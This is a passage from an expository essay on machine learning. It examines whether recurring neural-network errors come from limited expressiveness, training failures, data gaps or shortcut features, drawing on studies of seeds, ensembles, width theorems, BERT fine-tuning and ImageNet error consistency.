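A network can represent a rough version of the corner with weights far smaller than 320. This matters because gradient descent usually starts from small weights and may never reach 320, so perhaps "expressiveness" should mean what a network can do with weights of ordinary size. A single unit of slope 20 that switches on where $x + y \le 0.3$ cuts a triangle off the square. The triangle covers seven eighths of the corner and includes an area of only 0.01 from class B. Adding this unit, with a suitable output weight, to a network that misses the corner would reduce the error in this part of the square from 4% to 1.5%.

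In Meek's scheme, the missed corner is therefore a learner error, not a representation error. Unless the training objective penalised large weights, it is an optimisation error, which a different seed can sometimes fix.

Why would training leave 40 examples wrong for 10,000 epochs? Inoue does not say which objective he used for this task, and the answer may depend on it. Suppose it was the squared difference between the output and the label. The push that an example of class A gives to the output's weighted sum is then proportional to

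$$(1 - p_A) \times p_A(1 - p_A)$$

For a point near a border, with $p_A = 0.5$, this push is 0.125. For a corner point that the network confidently assigns to class B, with $p_A = 0.001$, it is about 0.001. The pushes from all 40 corner points together would add up to 0.04, less than the push from a single border point. A network that first learned the larger area and became sure that everything else was class B would then get little correction from the corner points. Under cross-entropy, the push is $1 - p_A$, which is close to 1 for each corner point, so the failure would be harder to explain.

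### What a row of failures shows

Inoue says that he repeated the training with different seeds but not how many times. By the same arithmetic as for restarts, $r$ failures in a row rule out, at the 5% level, only success rates above roughly $3/r$. Ten failures are therefore compatible with up to 26% of seeds finding the corner, twenty with up to 14% and a hundred with up to 3%.

Small networks can have similarly low success rates even when they can represent their task perfectly. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks to predict one step of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. They first set the weights of a 25-parameter network by hand so that it followed the rule exactly, then trained 64 networks of the same form from random starting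 weights. Only three (4.7%) learned the rule. The success rate passed 50% once the network was three times as wide.

A small network nearly always fails and a wider one succeeds, the same pattern that led Inoue to blame expressiveness. The hand-set weights rule out that explanation here. Springer and Kenyon prefer the explanation that a wide network contains many small subnetworks, so at least one is more likely to start from lucky weights.

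Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, varied the activation function of the same minimal network, which is the function each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. The original network used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In 16 runs each, networks with ReLU, sigmoid and the similar hyperbolic tangent never learned the rule. At the earlier success rate of 3 in 64, 16 runs in a row would fail 46% of the time, so the ReLU result alone doesn't show that the task is beyond a network of this size.

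Changing the activation function prevented the failure in nearly every run. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the same 25 parameters, 15 of 16 runs succeeded. With a quadratic function whose coefficients the network learns along with its weights, for a total of 34 parameters, all 128 runs succeeded. The success rate therefore depends on the training method as well as the network, and it can be near zero with one method and near one with another.

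How training gets stuck is easiest to see in an even simpler setting, where one small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student with as many units as its teacher can always represent the target by copying the teacher's weights. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) defines learnability as the share of random starts from which the student reaches zero error. Learnability varied widely between teachers of the same size. Even with two inputs, as in Inoue's task, students often failed, and they failed more often when the teacher had more units.

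For teachers with two units of opposite sign, the study found that a simplified form of training fails when both of the student's units converge to the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched. No small change to the weights then reduces the error, although a large one would. Something similar may have happened in Inoue's network, with several of the ten units crowded along the border of the larger area and none near the corner. This is a guess, because nobody has published the trained weights and the students in this study predicted a number instead of a class. The study also found that training the output weights faster than the rest raised the success rate for every type of teacher.

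### Width and connected decision regions

Some networks cannot represent certain decision regions, and the best argument for such a limit in a task like Inoue's is a theorem about width. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that certain narrow networks can produce only connected decision regions. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside it. Class A in Inoue's task is not connected, because every path within the square from the corner to the larger area crosses class B.

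For a network with one hidden layer, the theorem has three conditions:

- The hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, as the sigmoid is.
- The hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which for two inputs and two units means that the two units do not switch along parallel lines.

Every decision region of such a network is connected, whether or not its weights come from training. The third condition excludes almost no networks in practice, because random starting weights and noisy training almost never produce exactly parallel lines. A second version of the theorem covers deeper networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. It also requires an activation function whose outputs cover every value from minus infinity to infinity. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant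 instead of replacing them with zero, meets this requirement, but the sigmoid does not.

The proof works backwards from the output. The network assigns an input to class A when A's score is higher than every other class's. Each of these comparisons is linear in the hidden-unit values, so the combinations of values that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat surface. The combinations that satisfy all the comparisons form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Sigmoid units can produce only values between 0 and 1, which restricts the combinations to a box. The box is also convex, and the intersection of two convex sets is convex, so the combinations that give class A form a single connected region.

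To get back to the inputs, we first undo the sigmoid. This stretches the set but keeps it connected, because the sigmoid is continuous and never gives two inputs the same value. We then undo the weighted sums. This also keeps the set connected, provided that every combination of sums comes from some input, which is always true when the weights have full rank and there are no more units than inputs. If there are fewer units than inputs, each combination comes from a line or plane of inputs, and attaching a line or plane to every point of a connected set leaves it connected.

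With three hidden units and two inputs, the last step of the argument fails because the network maps the input space onto a curved two-dimensional sheet within the three-dimensional space of hidden values. A convex set can intersect this sheet in two separate patches, which correspond to two separate pieces of one decision region in the input space.

Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units on a two-input task in which one class had separate pieces inside a square. With two units, the network produced little more than a single dividing line. With three, it could produce a region in separate pieces, and networks with more units did so more easily. The theorem therefore stops applying when the layer has just one more unit than there are inputs, which is what they mean by calling the theorem tight.

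None of this limits Inoue's network, which has ten hidden units and two inputs. Even with two hidden units, the theorem rules out less than it seems to, because it applies to the whole plane and the task occupies only a square. Two pieces that look separate inside the square may join outside it.

In one such pair, unit 1 switches on where $x + 0.99y \le 0.3$, unit 2 switches on where $x + y \ge 1.2$, and the network predicts class A wherever either is on. Inside the square, class A then consists of a triangle at the corner and a second triangle opposite, with class B between them. The two dividing lines are not quite parallel and cross near the point (−89, 90). Beyond the crossing, both units are on, so the two parts of class A connect there, as the theorem requires, although no inputs come from that area.

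This network gets about 5.5% of the square wrong. Most of the error comes from two small triangles beside the larger area. They cover 4% of the square, and the network wrongly includes them in class A. Two units cannot trace the exact outline of the classes, but they can capture most of both the corner and the larger area.

The network's narrow width would have forced errors if the missed region had a different shape. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity. The result holds at any depth, for ReLU and for strictly increasing activation functions. Inoue's corner touches the edge of the square, so a piece that extends to infinity can cover it. If the missed region were instead an island in the middle of class B, any piece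 that covered it would have to reach the edge of the square. A network with two units per layer would then have to misclassify a strip of class B or miss the island.

Beise and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one. They trained 100 networks for each of 24 combinations of input dimension, depth and width. Networks no wider than the number of inputs never reached 100% accuracy, as the theorem guarantees. In some settings with 8 or 20 inputs, all 100 networks that were one unit wider also failed, although the researchers expected success to be possible. That expectation is weaker evidence that a solution exists than Springer and Kenyon's hand-set weights, because the theorem shows that the extra width is necessary but not whether it is sufficient. The wider networks' failures may come from training, but the results alone can't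 distinguish them from the failures that the theorem explains.

When the width limit applies, it can produce confident errors. Nguyen and colleagues took one image of a handwritten digit 1 and rotated it. Rotations of up to 5 degrees either way formed one class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees either way formed the other, so the second class had two separate parts. A network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units classified all the training images correctly, but the theorem implies that the region it assigns to the second class must connect those two parts. The researchers found a path between them along which the network gave the second class high confidence at every sampled step, even though many images on the path look like members of the first class. A new random seed may well move the path, but it cannot remove the need for one.

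The limit seems to matter little on ordinary image benchmarks. Beise and colleagues trained networks that were much narrower than the number of pixels and still fitted every training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They suggest that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. A connected decision region also does not in itself indicate a problem. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined sets of four images from the same predicted class into loops. For each of 6,000 loops, spread over six accurate ImageNet classifiers, they found a surface spanning the loop on which every checked image kept the same class. The images on such a surface need not look like natural photographs, so two parts of a class can join where no test image lies, much as the two triangles do far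 outside Inoue's square.

### A bias that averaging did not remove

Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) repeated Inoue's comparison at a larger scale in particle physics, with networks that predict a number instead of a class. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, they trained networks to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a particular outcome of a collision is. Their example was a collision of two gluons that produces two photons and another gluon. The exact calculation is slow, and a network that reproduces it could speed up simulations. They had 1.1 million computed examples and used about 777,000 for training.

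A small network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, overestimated the amplitude on 54.6% of test points. Measured as fractions of the true values, its overestimates added up to about 32,000 and its underestimates to about 9,000. Every member of the ensemble was biased toward overestimates, and so was their average. Cutting the training from 1,000 epochs to 100 barely changed this bias, which suggests that it was not simply due to too little training. A larger network, with three layers of 128 units, had almost no bias. Its overestimates and underestimates each added up to about 220.

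The bias was worst for the largest amplitudes, where the larger network reduced it by up to a factor of a hundred, though a small bias remained. Large amplitudes are rare in the training data, so both of Inoue's causes may contribute to the bias there.

Bahl and colleagues also measured how the error changed with the number of networks in the ensemble, up to 128. It fell as one over the square root of that number, then levelled off at a relative error of about 0.00005. The bias and variance formulas predict this shape. The networks shared a bias even though their training objective, unlike that of ordinary reruns, included a term that pushed their predictions apart.

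The small network's figures in the table of results call for caution because they are the same for a single member as for the whole ensemble, to the second decimal place, which would be unlikely if the members differed at all. The plots are better evidence because they show each member's errors separately, all displaced to the same side.

Bahl and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from limited expressivity. Their reasoning is the same as Inoue's and has the same gap, because a larger network can represent more but is also easier to train, as the Game of Life experiments show. Training the small network for ten times as long rules out short training as the cause, but every run may still have ended in a similar poor solution while a better one existed for the same 32 units. Nobody has written down weights that would settle the question, and nobody is likely to for a function this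 complicated. The study does establish that the bias was common to all the members, that adding members did not remove it, and that a larger network removed most of it.

### Limits of representation and limits of training

A network has a limit of representation if no setting of its weights gives the right answers. It has a limit of training if such a setting exists but the training method rarely or never finds it. Establishing a limit of representation takes a proof, like the midpoint argument for one hidden unit, and a single working set of weights refutes the claim. A limit of training depends on how often training finds a working set, which can change with the activation function, the starting weights or the learning rate.

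Restarting can distinguish the two, but a majority vote cannot. If 4.7% of runs captured Inoue's corner, 63 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A successful run would also be easy to recognise in Inoue's task, because the training set contains about 40 points from the corner. A run that misses them misclassifies 4% of the training data, and one that captures them does visibly better, a signal that was not available for the pet photographs.

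When a network is too small to represent the correct classifier, new seeds cannot remove all of its errors, but this alone does not make every seed fail in the same place. A network with a single hidden unit must get at least one of the points (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9) wrong, but it can get any two of them right. If a third of the seeds failed on each point, a vote over many seeds would be right on all three, even though no single network was. Training would not divide the failures so evenly, because missing the corner misclassifies only 4% of the square, while missing the larger area misclassifies 28% and assigning everything to class A misclassifies 68%. Any run that trained reasonably well would get the corner wrong, and so would the vote.

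## Controlled experiments on data gaps and simple rules

About 40 of Inoue's 1,000 training points fell in the corner that his network missed. With only 50 training points, the corner might have received none. If a region holds a fraction $q$ of all inputs and the training set consists of $n$ independent random draws, the chance that no example lands in the region is

$$(1-q)^n$$

For the corner, $q = 0.04$, so the probability that 50 points all miss it is $0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$. This probability falls below 5% with 74 points and is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ with 1,000.

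A large training set can still have gaps, because rare inputs usually come in many kinds, each of them rare. Suppose the same 4% of inputs consists of 40 kinds with probability 0.001 each. A training set of 1,000 examples misses any particular kind with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so it will miss about 15 of the 40.

The formula assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive. That assumption fails for the white dogs, which are missing because whoever collected the photographs included only black dogs. Within that source $q$ is zero, so the chance of a gap is 1 for every $n$, and more photographs from the same source would not help.

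### New seeds, resamples and fresh data

Changing the random seed doesn't change the training examples, so if the first run had no training points in a corner of the input space, later runs won't have any there either.

Some ensembles, such as random forests, also vary the data by bootstrapping. Each resample draws $n$ examples from the training set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are left out. A resample can omit examples but cannot add new ones, so it never fills a gap and may open others. If a training set of 50 has a single point in the corner, a resample omits it with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. The probability of omitting every corner point falls to 0.13 with two points and 0.05 with three.

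New data can fill the gap. Suppose five people each collect their own 50 points and train a network on them, and assume, generously, that a network can learn the corner from a single point there. Each network misses the corner with probability 0.13, and a majority of the five misses it with probability 0.018. One network trained on all 250 points would miss it with probability 0.00004. The improvement comes from the new examples, and pooling them makes better use of them than voting among separately trained networks.

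### Rules that agree on the training data

The network still assigns a class to inputs from a region with no training data, and that class may be right. Errors can arise when two rules fit the training data equally well but assign different classes in that region.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies a classifier that labels strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The classifier could learn that a valid string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, or it could learn a stricter rule that the brackets must also nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule. Both rules fit the training data, and the test uses only strings on which they disagree. A model that learned the nesting rule scores 100% on this test, and one that learned the counting rule scores 0%.

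As with the white dogs, the effect of a new seed depends on the inductive bias. If nearly every run learns the counting rule, voting will not help. If the runs split, $e(x)$ for every string in the gap equals the share of runs that learned the counting rule, so a large vote gets the entire region right or the entire region wrong. A data gap therefore leads to errors that recur in every run only when the inductive bias makes every run generalize to the gap in the same wrong way.

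In some simple models, chance does not affect which rule is learned. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) studies inputs with a reliable signal and a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights switches to the shortcut once the shortcut's average correlation with the label passes a threshold. That training objective has a single best solution, so every seed that trains to completion ends with the same rule. The rule fails only where the shortcut no longer holds.

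Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the matter has to be settled by experiment.

### Networks that all choose the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with features of measurable simplicity. In a linear feature, one class takes values between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a $k$-slab feature, the two classes alternate in $k$ stripes, which take $k-1$ thresholds to separate.

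Shah and colleagues trained networks of several designs on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the class perfectly on its own. They then shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab features had no effect, so the networks were using only the linear feature. A wide network given 249 slab features and one linear feature did the same. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100%, so neither limited capacity nor too little data explains why the networks had ignored the slabs.

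The result was the same with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when given only the photographs. No training picture shows a 0 above a truck, so such pictures are a data gap, and all four networks classified them by the digit. Swapping the photographs left the networks' scores almost unchanged, so confidence on a 0 above a truck should be about as high as on a familiar picture. If the photograph determined the correct label, these pictures would form a missed region much like the white dogs.

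Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and many noise features. After training, the weights on the linear feature are far larger than those on the slab feature. The probability of this approaches 1 as the number of features grows, so in high dimensions nearly every seed gives the same result. The theorem covers only a small, fixed number of training steps.

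Their ensemble experiment compared two datasets on which a single network scored about 75%. The first had one noisy linear feature and many noiseless 7-slab features. For half of the examples, the linear feature took a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class. A network that uses only this feature can classify all of the clean examples and half of the noisy ones correctly, for 75% accuracy, whereas one that uses the slabs could reach 100%. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%.

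The other dataset had only 5-slab features, all equally simple, and so few training examples that each network overfitted. An ensemble of 5 gained about 15 points and an ensemble of 10 about 20. Because of their random starting weights, different networks learned different features, so their mistakes differed and averaging removed many of them.

The ensemble could have exceeded 75% only if some members had used the slabs, and none did. Within the noisy band, the linear feature carries no information about the class, so a network that relies on it gets about half of the band right, however it divides the band up. Shah and colleagues attribute the flat result to the members all misclassifying the same inputs, but voting would not have helped even if the members had disagreed there.

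The experiment is strong evidence that networks trained from different seeds can share a bias, but weaker evidence about missed regions. All the inputs that the linear rule gets wrong lie within 0.1 of its boundary, so the networks may have had low confidence on many of them. The training data also had no gap, because half of it fell in the noisy band. In Meek's terms this was a learner error, because the networks fitted many of the noisy examples one by one when they could have learned a slab feature that explained them all.

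Making the random starting weights ten times smaller or larger had no effect on the bias toward the linear feature. On a dataset with less noise, a search over 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size and similar settings also had no effect. The bias did weaken when a network started from weights already trained on the slab features. That network kept some of its reliance on them after the linear feature appeared. Ordinary random starting weights are very unlikely to come near such weights, so when every seed fails, researchers have tested only the usual random starts.

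### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a gap in the training data that the model handled differently from run to run. BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large body of text. Researchers fine-tune it for a task by training it further on labelled examples. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the answer.

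The 100 models had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, which includes pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For instance, "The artist mentioned the senators" does not follow from "The senators mentioned the artist". Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

The training data did not establish whether a sentence built from another's words always follows from it. A model can do well on this data either by checking for shared words and ignoring who did what to whom, or by keeping track of subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training is about equally likely to reach any of many solutions, so small random differences in starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches.

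Voting would mostly have made things worse, even though this might seem an ideal case for an ensemble. The 100 models averaged only 19% accuracy on swaps, so the average $e(x)$ was 0.81. If all swaps were equally hard, a vote of five would be wrong 95% of the time. Even if some swaps were much easier than others, a vote of all 100 could be right on at most about 38% of them, twice the average accuracy, for the same reason that a vote can at most double the average error.

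HANS has other sentence types in which shared words are misleading. The last column shows the result of the formula for a vote of five, again assuming that all items of a type are equally hard.

| Sentence type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Vote of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 59% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 67% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
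| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% | 95% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | over 99.9% |

In a typical item from the passive group, a model must decide whether "The senators helped the managers" follows from "The senators were helped by the managers". All 100 models almost always wrongly answered yes. On at least four other sentence types, no model scored above 5%. So with the same training data and pretrained model, errors varied greatly with the seed on some sentences and hardly at all on others. Whether the seed matters for a given network can change from one gap to the next.

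Restarting and keeping the best run would have helped more than voting, but the best model on swaps still scored only 66%, where guessing scores 50%. That model would also have been hard to identify from the standard test, because all 100 models scored within 1.2 points of each other on it.

The models also shared errors on the standard test, where all 100 mislabelled the same 526 of 9,815 items, or 5.4%. The average model got about 16% wrong, so roughly a third of its mistakes were common to all 100. Some of the 526 items arguably have the wrong label. Others require counting or everyday knowledge, and in some the two sentences share most of their words but one does not follow from the other, as in HANS. McCoy and colleagues recorded the models' answers but not their confidence, so the study does not show how many of the shared errors were confident.

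All 100 copies also started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made them more alike. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 versions of BERT from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On the HANS items where shared words mislead, two models with the same pretraining seed gave the same answer 88% of the time, compared with 82% for two models with different pretraining seeds. Accuracy on these items varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. An error that appears with every fine-tuning seed may therefore come from one particular pretrained model, and $e(x)$ has a definite value only once it is clear which random choices the seed controls.

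### How training data changes the split between runs

Later experiments varied the training data to find out what makes runs agree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary instead and produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fit both rules.

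Qin and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements unchanged. They varied only these statements and trained 50 seeds on each version. When the statements never had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule for questions. When every statement had such a clause, most seeds learned it. All the models scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so that test did not reveal the difference.

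None of the copied statements was a question, so none fell in the gap, but they still changed how the trained model handled it. This is apparently because copying sentences with interrupting clauses favours a model that represents grammatical structure. Retraining with a new seed almost never helped with one set of statements and was rarely needed with another.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave unpredictable results. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 0% or 100% on the questions that separate the rules. Others swung between the rules throughout training, so their final accuracy depended on when training stopped. The results also depended on how many distinct sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than 5, the models memorised the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule.

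An average over seeds can hide such splits. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results from 80 seeds on the same question task. When 90% of the relevant data favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, while a few scored 0%. A vote among the six-layer networks would be right on essentially every question, because only a minority learned the wrong rule. For the three-layer networks, the result of a vote depends on whether they all fail on the same 30% of questions, which the average does not show.

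In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that training examples that contradict a shortcut make runs less likely to adopt it with some networks but not others. Their inputs were lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to tell whether the sum was odd or even. A network could use the shortcut of checking whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training and counted how many of 30 seeds led to a network that learned the true rule.

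| Training examples that fit the shortcut | Seeds that learned the true rule, one-layer network | Seeds that learned the true rule, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

When the shortcut held for 90% of training examples, the one-layer network followed it in all 30 runs, as expected. It correctly classified nearly every example that fitted the shortcut and misclassified nearly every example that contradicted it. The network was large enough to learn the true rule, since a third of its runs did so when the shortcut was useless. There was also no data gap, because about 1,600 of its 16,384 training examples contradicted the shortcut. Thirty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%.

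The two-layer network did better as the shortcut became more reliable. Chou and Hoang propose that the network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the examples that fit the shortcut produce almost no error and stop influencing the weights. The remaining 10% would then dominate training and push the network toward the true rule. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by intervening in training. The pattern also changed on some of their other tasks, so it does not hold in general.

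The definition of success is lenient. A run counts if, at any check during training, it correctly classified every test example that contradicted the shortcut. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. A vote among the final networks would have failed, even though most had classified these examples correctly earlier in training.

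Training examples can also determine which features a network learns to compare in image tasks. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned pretrained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. When the training objects had colour and texture, the networks could compare those without comparing outlines. A vision transformer trained on such objects had a median accuracy of 50.0% over five seeds on plain black squiggles, the score a model would get by giving every pair the same answer. The same network trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% on the three other kinds of object.

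Even then, one of the five seeds trained on squiggles did much worse than the rest. Of the many combinations of network and training set in the study, only one other showed such a split, with two weak seeds out of five. Five seeds are too few to measure how often a rare failure happens, but they show that an unusual seed can do either better or worse than the others. A seed may stand out because it missed a rule that the others learned.

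A run that fails in this way may still look successful. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a study of language models, 2 of 24 runs failed to learn a task that requires combining known steps, both in settings with little supervision. The failed runs fitted their training data well and gave their own outputs higher probability than successful runs did at the same level of supervision, so choosing the most confident run would have favoured the failures.

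### When ensembles help against a shortcut

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) measured how the benefit of an ensemble depends on the strength of a shortcut. The inputs were black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of $N$ background photographs, so a network could identify the class from the background alone. No training example contradicted this shortcut. Hidayat made the shortcut harder to learn by raising $N$ from 1 to 64, which gave the network more backgrounds to memorise.

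The test used the same backgrounds but assigned each set to a different digit. A small convolutional network, trained to minimise squared error, gave these results:

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

With very few backgrounds, nearly every prediction followed the background, and averaging had almost no effect. With 32 or more, single networks already relied mainly on the digit. Averaging helped most in between, at $N = 8$, where the gain was 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8) and the share of predictions that followed the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. This is roughly what we would expect from the voting arithmetic if the shortcut misled some runs but not most at $N = 8$.

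Familiar backgrounds also lowered accuracy more than new ones. At $N = 4$, the average of eight networks scored 42.1% on digits over familiar photographs paired with the wrong digit, compared with 67.6% over photographs the networks had never seen. A memorised background leads every network to the same wrong class. Without that shared wrong answer, the networks' errors on new photographs probably vary more, so averaging removes more of them. Hidayat cautions that this is not the only difference between the two tests, since new photographs are also unlike the training data in other ways.

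The result for $N = 8$ does not hold for training with cross-entropy, where a single network scored about 38% and an averaged ensemble of eight scored about 37%. The ensemble's largest gain under cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at $N = 16$. Larger networks relied on the background at values of $N$ where the small one had largely stopped doing so, probably because they could memorise more photographs. At $N = 8$, a single network with nearly three times as many weights scored only 13.0%. New seeds therefore help only in a narrow range of $N$, which depends on the training objective and the size of the network.

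## Training the same network again on image benchmarks

Hidayat built the shortcut into his digits, so he knew in advance which images would mislead a network. Researchers don't know this about ordinary photographs, so they train networks several times on a standard benchmark and look for test images that every run gets wrong.

### Inoue's ImageNet test

Inoue trained two copies of GoogLeNet with identical settings, so only the random numbers differed. He ran the first copy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, sorted the photographs by that copy's confidence and divided them into ten bands of 5,000. He then averaged the two copies' outputs.

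In the most confident band, the first network misclassified 43 photographs, and the second gave the same wrong answer on all 43. In the next band, the first misclassified 139, and the second gave a different answer on 3 of them. The new seed corrected at most 3 of these 182 mistakes. The second network repeated about 98% of them, which is a fair estimate of the average repeat rate but gives little information about $e(x)$ for any one photograph.

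Averaging lowered the error rate only among photographs classified with less confidence. From the 50th to the 60th percentile, the error rate was 29.6% with or without the second network. Inoue found the same pattern with the older, less accurate AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50.

The unchanged error rates are weaker evidence than the matching answers. Inoue sorted the photographs by the first network's confidence, so that network was probably more confident than the second in the top bands, and averaging the two would then give its answer even where the second disagreed. The error rate can also stay the same if averaging corrects some mistakes but adds as many new ones. The 29.6% figure therefore doesn't establish that the two networks made the same mistakes in that band.

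Inoue also tried AlexNet as the first network and GoogLeNet as the second. Adding a second AlexNet had not helped between the 20th and 40th percentiles, but adding GoogLeNet did. Inoue attributes the improvement to a more capable network avoiding some of AlexNet's confident mistakes. Easier training could also explain it, as in his two-dimensional task.

GoogLeNet did no better than AlexNet on the fifth of images where AlexNet was most confident. Errors that remain after both a new seed and a better design may come from the photographs or their labels.

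### Images that all networks get right or wrong

*Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 networks on the same 50,000 photographs. Most were versions of ResNet-18 that differed from a base version in one respect, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). One had a different design, and one combined several changes.

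All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. On the other 37.5%, some were right and some were wrong. Their average accuracy was 69%. If every photograph were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of photographs and all 13 would be wrong on practically none. Instead, nearly half of the average network's mistakes were on photographs that every network got wrong.

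Thirteen failures don't imply that $e(x)$ is 1. If 90% of runs get a photograph wrong, 13 in a row will all get it wrong 25% of the time. The networks may also have given different wrong answers to the same photograph, since the count covers only whether each was right.

To compare networks in pairs, the study used error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020). Two networks agree on an image, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected rate of agreement is

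$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed rate, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with this one:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The agreement measure $\kappa$ is 0 if two networks are both right or both wrong only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they make errors on exactly the same images. Meding and colleagues found values around 0.7. For two networks with 69% accuracy, chance agreement is 57%, and $\kappa = 0.7$ means they agree on 87% of images. The second network then misclassifies 79% of the images that the first gets wrong, compared with 31% if their errors were unrelated.

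Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently.

For networks that differ only by seed, there is also a direct link to the per-input error rate. Two runs are both wrong on an image with probability $e(x)^2$, and substituting this into the definition gives

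$$\kappa = \frac{\text{variance of } e(x) \text{ across images}}{\bar e\,(1-\bar e)}$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error rate. The value reaches 1 only if every image has an $e(x)$ of exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0.7 means that most of the variation lies between images and relatively little between runs.

The measure ignores which wrong class a network gives, and Klein and colleagues point out that it can't be high when the two accuracies differ a lot. For a rough comparison, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people on distorted images.

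Error consistency stayed near 0.7 whatever Meding and colleagues changed. Changing the network's design altered the errors about as little as random variation in the graphics card's arithmetic. The team then compared 11 far more varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. At least 10 of the 11 models were correct on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. The shared errors are therefore not peculiar to ResNet-18 and must have a source common to very different networks.

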